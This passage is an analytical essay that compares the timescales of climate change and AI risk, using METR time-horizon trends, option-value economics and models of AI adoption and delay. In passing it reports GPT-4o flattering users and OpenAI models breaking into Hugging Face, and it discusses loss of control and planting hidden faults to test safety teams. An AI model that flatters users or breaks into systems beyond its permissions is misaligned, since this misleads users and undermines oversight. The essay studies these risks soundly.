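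AI's performance on real work seems to lag far behind its performance on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. For tasks on which the models succeed 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If performance on real work improved at METR's rate, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones. He considers the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would make the internal horizons look too short.

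Time horizons also have statistical problems. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that equal multiples of the horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a constant unit like the degree Celsius. If so, it makes sense to ask whether a model has improved, but not whether it has become twice as capable.

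The doubling time is less uncertain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

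### The cost of a three-year delay

Suppose that governments postpone action on both problems by three years. For the climate, assume that emissions stay at about 40 billion tonnes a year and that countries then make the same cuts they would have made earlier. The delay adds exactly three years of emissions:

3 × 40 = 120 billion tonnes
120 × 0.45 / 1,000 ≈ 0.05 °C

The delay would add 0.03 to 0.08 °C of warming, based on the IPCC's likely range for warming per tonne of CO2. Although that looks small, removing the extra 120 billion tonnes later at $200 a tonne would cost $24 trillion.

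For AI, METR's current rate is one doubling of the time horizon every 3.6 months, or ten doublings in three years. That would multiply the horizon by 1,024, so a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time human work. The result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's current rate) | 10 | About 1,000 times |
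| 4 months (10% slower) | 9 | About 500 times |
| 7 months (the average rate from 2019 to 2025) | 5.1 | About 35 times |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 times |

How dangerous a model is depends on its time horizon, but also on what it tends to do, who can use it, what access it has and how well defences have improved, so a horizon a thousand times as long doesn't make a model a thousand times as dangerous. Most of what happens during the three years might also be easy to undo. The added chance of an irreversible event would be the figure to compare with 0.05 °C. If that chance stayed at 0.1% a year, the delay would add about 0.3%, and if it started there and doubled every year, about 0.7%. Nobody knows the true figure, and it can't be worked out from time horizons.

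The trend may not hold for three years either. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66, and she thought her guess was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January guess, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

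Progress could also speed up, because AI now helps to develop AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems, less than a year away.

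That extrapolation is hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Epoch AI also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and warns that it may not extend to other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI helps the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but OpenAI expects its overall progress to be slower than those measures suggest.

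Delaying action on climate change for three years does a fairly well-known amount of harm, which grows steadily. With AI, the same delay could do almost no harm or an enormous amount, and people might not learn which until the three years were over.

### Whether slowness makes climate change worse

Slowness arguably makes things worse because commitment to future harm builds up before the harm is visible. By the time a coastal town floods every winter, the sea-level rise of the following century is largely settled. In the formula for extra commitment, a long wait for visible harm likewise adds to the total, even if people then decide quickly.

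People also seem to misjudge slow systems. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding public complacency about climate change*, tested graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most believed that the amount of greenhouse gas in the air could level off while emissions still exceeded what natural processes remove. This is like expecting a bath to stop filling while more water runs in than drains out. Someone who believes this will think it is safe to wait for clear evidence of harm and then cut emissions a little.

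On the other hand, slowness gives people time to learn. Scientists predicted the warming before it was obvious, and engineers had decades to find replacements for coal and oil. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did when the essay appeared. If the world had needed to give up fossil fuels within five years of the first warning, it would have had to do it with 1970s technology. Warming is also gradual, so countries that act late can still prevent some of it.

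Both arguments are right, because slow change helps people who act on forecasts and hurts those who wait until they can see the damage. Climate policy has involved a good deal of both acting on forecasts and waiting, which may be why it has avoided the worst projections without stopping the warming.

### Whether AI's speed leaves time to correct mistakes

AI seems to have an advantage over climate change because many of its failures show up early. Users noticed within days that GPT-4o flattered them, and OpenAI changed its monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If dangerous behaviour usually appears first in a mild form, people can correct it before it does lasting damage.

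Visible harm doesn't guarantee a response, though. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, says that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to change in proportion to the problem. It explains this with the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and replacement ideas at the same time. The essay suggests that AI safety has the ideas but still lacks a broad movement, and that attention to the Hugging Face incident will fade as it did after each climate disaster.

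The climate comparison looks about half right so far. OpenAI changed its procedures faster than the comparison would suggest, but Congress has been about as slow as it would suggest. The House bill on AI kill switches was still in committee in mid-September.

Prideaux (2026), in *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, objects to the attention AI gets, arguing that climate change is already destroying homes and ecosystems while people are more captivated by an imagined AI apocalypse. Her examples are a good reason not to neglect the climate, but they don't show that AI would take longer to become irreversible. They also weaken the hope that visible harm from AI would be enough to make people act.

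Several writers who compare the two problems think AI leaves less time. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, said in 2023 that he didn't want to devalue climate change but that AI "might end up being more urgent" (Fortune, 2023). He added that climate change at least has an obvious remedy, which is to stop burning carbon. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that the world took too long to respond to climate change and "can't afford the same delay with AI", according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. Both men helped build the technology and know it well, but neither offered a measurement of its pace.

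Chatonsky (2026) writes in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* that the institutional response to climate change took about forty years to build and is still inadequate, and he thinks the world is barely taking AI seriously. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* expects AI to move faster than climate change, possibly much faster, yet it recommends patiently building organisations and political relationships first, on the grounds that the really serious risks would come later. That advice was sensible in 2023, when the essay appeared, but it is riskier if models improve several times while an organisation is still hiring staff.

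The best reason for optimism about AI is that fewer people have to agree than on climate change. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts the billions of people who emit carbon dioxide with the handful of leading AI companies and the dozen or two governments that matter. A group that small can act quickly, but this advantage may not last for any particular AI ability, because open-weight models catch up within months.

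Some risks from AI, such as dependence on it, build up over years. Dependence resembles carbon dioxide more than a faulty chatbot, because society can become committed to the harm long before it is visible. A government that has learned to respond quickly to AI incidents could still miss growing dependence, because it might not cause an incident.

### Signs that AI leaves too little time

The most direct evidence would be a record of dates for each dangerous ability. For hacking, for example, researchers could record when a tester first found the ability in a closed model, when an open-weight model matched it, and when most hospitals had installed defences against it. Suppose open-weight models caught up after five months but hospitals needed twelve. The hospitals would be exposed for seven months. One case might be bad luck, but a gap that grew from one ability to the next would show that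 defences were falling further behind.

Testers may also fall behind. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and in May 2026 it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It published results on harder tasks six months later. At the current growth rate, time horizons would have about tripled in those six months. If developers regularly released or replaced models before outsiders had finished testing them, people would be making decisions about models that were no longer the most capable.

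The gap Naam describes is worth watching for the same reason. If horizons on messy, real tasks stay far below the test results and grow slowly, institutions probably have years longer than METR's trend suggests. If the gap closes within a few months, the tests will have been the better guide, and institutions will have much less time.

Researchers could also count how many generations of models appear between an incident and the rule meant to prevent a repeat. A rule that arrives one generation late may still cover the newest models. If rules regularly came five generations late and testers found that the newer models failed in ways the rules didn't cover, lawmakers could no longer rely on correcting mistakes afterward. They would have to decide in advance what to do if a model showed a particular ability, and give someone the power to act on the same day.

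## Whether irreversibility is a reason to hold back

When people can't count on correcting a mistake, they have a reason to wait until they know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness area before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. They showed that if an act is irreversible and people will learn more later, keeping the choice open is worth more than an ordinary sum of expected values suggests, because the sum leaves out the chance to act later with better information. Economists call this extra value option value, and it exists even for people who don't mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

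### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering an AI system for its tax offices. If it deploys the system now, it earns $10 million in the first year. After that, the system has an 80% chance of earning another $100 million and a 20% chance of losing $300 million, perhaps because taxpayers learn to deceive it.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, if the government can withdraw the system after a year | 10 + 0.8 × 100 | 90 |
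| Deploy now, if it can't | 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 30 |
| Wait a year and learn the answer | 0.8 × 100 | 80 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |

If the government can easily withdraw the system, it should deploy it at once, because it earns the extra 10 and can still avoid the loss. If withdrawal is impossible, it should wait, even though deploying now has a positive expected value. But if it would learn nothing from waiting a year, it should deploy now, because it would otherwise face the same gamble later without having earned the 10. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to hold back only if waiting brings information.

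In the example, learning raises the value of waiting from 20 to 80. The difference of 60 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this from the option value used in investment theory, which is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of acting at once, or 80 − 30 = 50.

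Waiting can be the better choice even if the government isn't sure to learn the answer. If the chance of learning it is q, waiting is worth 20 + 60q, which is more than the 30 from deploying now whenever q is more than one in six. But if deploying now earned more than 60 in the first year instead of 10, waiting would be a mistake even if the government were certain to learn the answer by doing so.

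Waiting also has to preserve a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the theory to companies adopting AI, notes that whoever waits needs a credible right to act later, a limit on losses and a meaningful decision still to make. A country that holds back while its rivals deploy a dangerous system may miss the gain of 10 and still suffer much of the loss of 300.

### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

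Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so option value seems to favour emitting less until people know how harmful the warming will be. But money spent on equipment to cut emissions is also hard to recover. Kolstad (1996) pointed out in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* that people will regret their past emissions if warming turns out to be severe, or their spending on controls if it turns out to be mild.

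In several models from the 1990s, the irreversibility of investment in emission controls mattered more than the irreversibility of carbon build-up. In Kolstad's simulations, the first was a reason to invest less in controls now, while the second was not a reason to invest more. Ulph and Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that for most of the parameter values they tried, people who expect to learn more about the damage should cut emissions less now than people who don't.

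Past emissions restrict later choices only if people come to want less carbon dioxide in the air than they can get by ending emissions. In the 1990s, people could expect to respond to bad news about the climate by cutting emissions faster. That is less true today, because even the lowest current emissions scenarios pass 1.5 °C of warming, and people would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air to get back below it.

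Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives a numerical example. A pollutant does $20 of damage per ton each year, and the damage drifts unpredictably. For $2 billion, society can permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Under an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, it should do so once the damage reaches $16 per ton. Pindyck's rule is to wait until the damage reaches $32, because it might fall later and society couldn't recover the $2 billion. With twice as much uncertainty, the threshold rises to about $60.

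Pindyck assumes that 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If none disappeared, his formula would give a threshold of about $21, so permanent pollution weakens the case for waiting but doesn't eliminate it. Waiting is the better choice in his models because adopting the policy commits society to the whole future path of cuts, while waiting another month adds only a month's emissions.

Pindyck concedes that it may be extreme to treat every cost of the policy as sunk. His model also leaves out the investments people make when they delay. A utility that puts off buying clean equipment may instead build a coal station, which is also a sunk cost and produces emissions for decades.

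Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, found that the irreversibility of greenhouse gas had a stronger effect than the irreversibility of the equipment, the opposite of what the earlier models concluded. This was partly because they defined irreversibility differently and partly because they modeled catastrophe differently. A fixed yearly chance of catastrophe acts like a higher discount rate, since the world may end whatever people do. Narain and Fisher made the chance grow with the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, so cutting emissions early reduces the danger.

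No general theorem establishes whether irreversibility is a reason to hold back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that irreversibility favours holding back in more cases than economists had recognised, but not if people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

Narain and Fisher's assumptions seem closer to what scientists now know, because more warming does make it more likely that an ice sheet will cross a threshold. Investing in clean energy unnecessarily would also waste less money now than in the 1990s. Even if warming proved harmless, a wind farm would still produce electricity, so its owner would have wasted only the extra cost over a fossil-fuel plant, and that has fallen a great deal.

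### How fast to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology is harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then can't switch back. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output.

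On these numbers, the chance that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The best plan is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and speed up adoption later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

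In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. They assume a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and delay loses a smaller share of the benefits when growth is fast. They discount the future at 4% a year, so if the technology grows at 3.8%, its distant benefits count for nearly as much as its early ones. A 20-year delay then loses only about 4% of the value of everything the technology would ever produce, compared with about 24% at 2.6% growth. But if the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

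Acemoglu and Lensman offer the 40 and 60 years as illustrations rather than recommendations, and stress how uncertain their numbers are. They also assume that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, although in reality developers fund research partly from sales. Their more robust finding is that companies adopt the technology too quickly when others bear part of the damage.

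They also assume that people learn about the danger simply because time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harm shows up only when people use the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

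Gans finds that if people learn only by doing and adoption is reversible, society should adopt AI fully at once, even if it is somewhat pessimistic, because it finds out sooner whether AI is harmful and can stop if it is. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic society should hold back somewhat, while a moderately pessimistic one may still do best to adopt a little in order to learn.

His assumptions change the tax-office example. Suppose that the government can't withdraw the system from any office that has it, and that if the system is harmful, using it in a share x of the offices gives a chance x of finding out within the year. If no harm appears, the government extends it to all the offices. The expected value is:

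20 + 70x − 60x²

The value is 20 if no office uses the system at first and 30 if all of them do, but it reaches about 40 if 58% do. A pilot in a tenth of the offices is worth only 26 because it would probably miss the harm, but it would be worth 75 if it were certain to reveal the harm. The case for a pilot therefore depends heavily on how well it detects problems.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an AI system immediately or must test it in a "sandbox", a restricted trial. After the trial, the regulator would approve the release or withdraw the system. The paper finds that taxes alone don't work as well, partly because the regulator can't observe how dangerous the developer expects its system to be.

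### What delay costs

Waiting also causes permanent losses. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so that many people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. It may be sensible to wait for a better surgeon, but the patient could die in the meantime.

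Bostrom supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises their life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

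When Bostrom assumes that safety can improve over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because waiting soon becomes unnecessary if safety improves very fast and is pointless if it improves very slowly. In many of the cases he considers, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

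His argument is a good reason to consider the harm of delay, but that harm may be small compared with the risk. If we generously assume that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to about 62 million deaths, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If we count only the lives of people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough.

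An average life expectancy also hides how unevenly the possible outcomes are spread. At a risk of 97%, everyone would almost certainly die soon in exchange for a small chance of an extremely long life, and most people would presumably refuse. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds it abhorrent to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances. Bostrom himself, in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, says he wouldn't argue that it is correct to count only existing people. When he counted future generations in *Astronomical waste* (2003), he concluded that safety mattered far more than speed.

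Restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them. *Radical Optionality* warns that governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early, but may lose the chance to act if they wait too long. The 1973 US ban on civil supersonic flights over land lasted more than 50 years. Even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage inventors. Gans cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability law might be extended.

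So far, governments have lifted restrictions on AI quickly. Italy's block on ChatGPT lasted about four weeks, and the American controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three. But both affected products already on sale and in use. Fewer people would campaign to end a ban on a system that nobody had built. An expiry date would help, because the ban would then end unless lawmakers decided to renew it. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) similarly suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility.

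### When waiting pays

The tax-office example can combine the two facts that matter most. Let q again be the chance that waiting reveals the answer, and let s be the chance that the government can't withdraw a system it has deployed. If a year of full use always reveals the answer, deploying now is worth 90 − 60s and waiting is worth 20 + 60q, so waiting is better when:

q + s > 7/6

The government should deploy if the chance of being stuck and the chance of learning are both 50%, but wait if both are 75%. The threshold depends on the made-up payoffs, but waiting generally makes sense only when there is both a substantial risk of being stuck and a good prospect of learning.

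For a closed chatbot, s is close to zero, so there is little reason to wait even if tests would be informative. For published model weights, s is close to one, but a staged release like that of GLM-5.3 lets the developer learn a good deal first. Dependence on AI is harder to judge, because people may discover the harm only by using AI, after their skills have faded. That is a reason for some hospitals and schools to keep working without AI.

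Learning by doing could itself cause a loss of control, so waiting helps only if research makes later systems safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that, working at full speed, could build AI better than top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control along the way. In the model, a regulator wants to keep the risk to roughly 1% a month but delay development by no more than a year, because a rival might catch up.

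In Gan's scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. If the company uses all its computing power for that research, it can halve the danger every 2.9 months, so it needs about 17 of the 30 available months to make the system safe enough. If the research were half as productive, the company would need about 34 months, and no plan could meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

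Under Gan's plan, the company does only safety research at first and then develops the new systems at the original pace. Even if the research is about 30% less productive than he expects, the plan lowers the total risk to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. Slowing down without doing more safety research could increase the risk, because existing systems would remain in use longer while each new advance stayed just as dangerous. Gan takes his numbers from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

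Researchers could begin to measure how much they would learn from a delay by planting hidden faults in a model and recording how many a safety team finds each month. They could also list the harms that AI systems have caused after release and check how many had shown up in earlier tests. If most had, waiting for tests would be very useful. Researchers would learn much less from a delay spent on the same tests if most of the harms had appeared only in use, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

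For the climate, the key figure is the extra cost of clean equipment over the fossil-fuel equipment it replaces. If that extra cost is close to zero, people will have almost no reason to regret cutting emissions early, even if warming turns out milder than expected.
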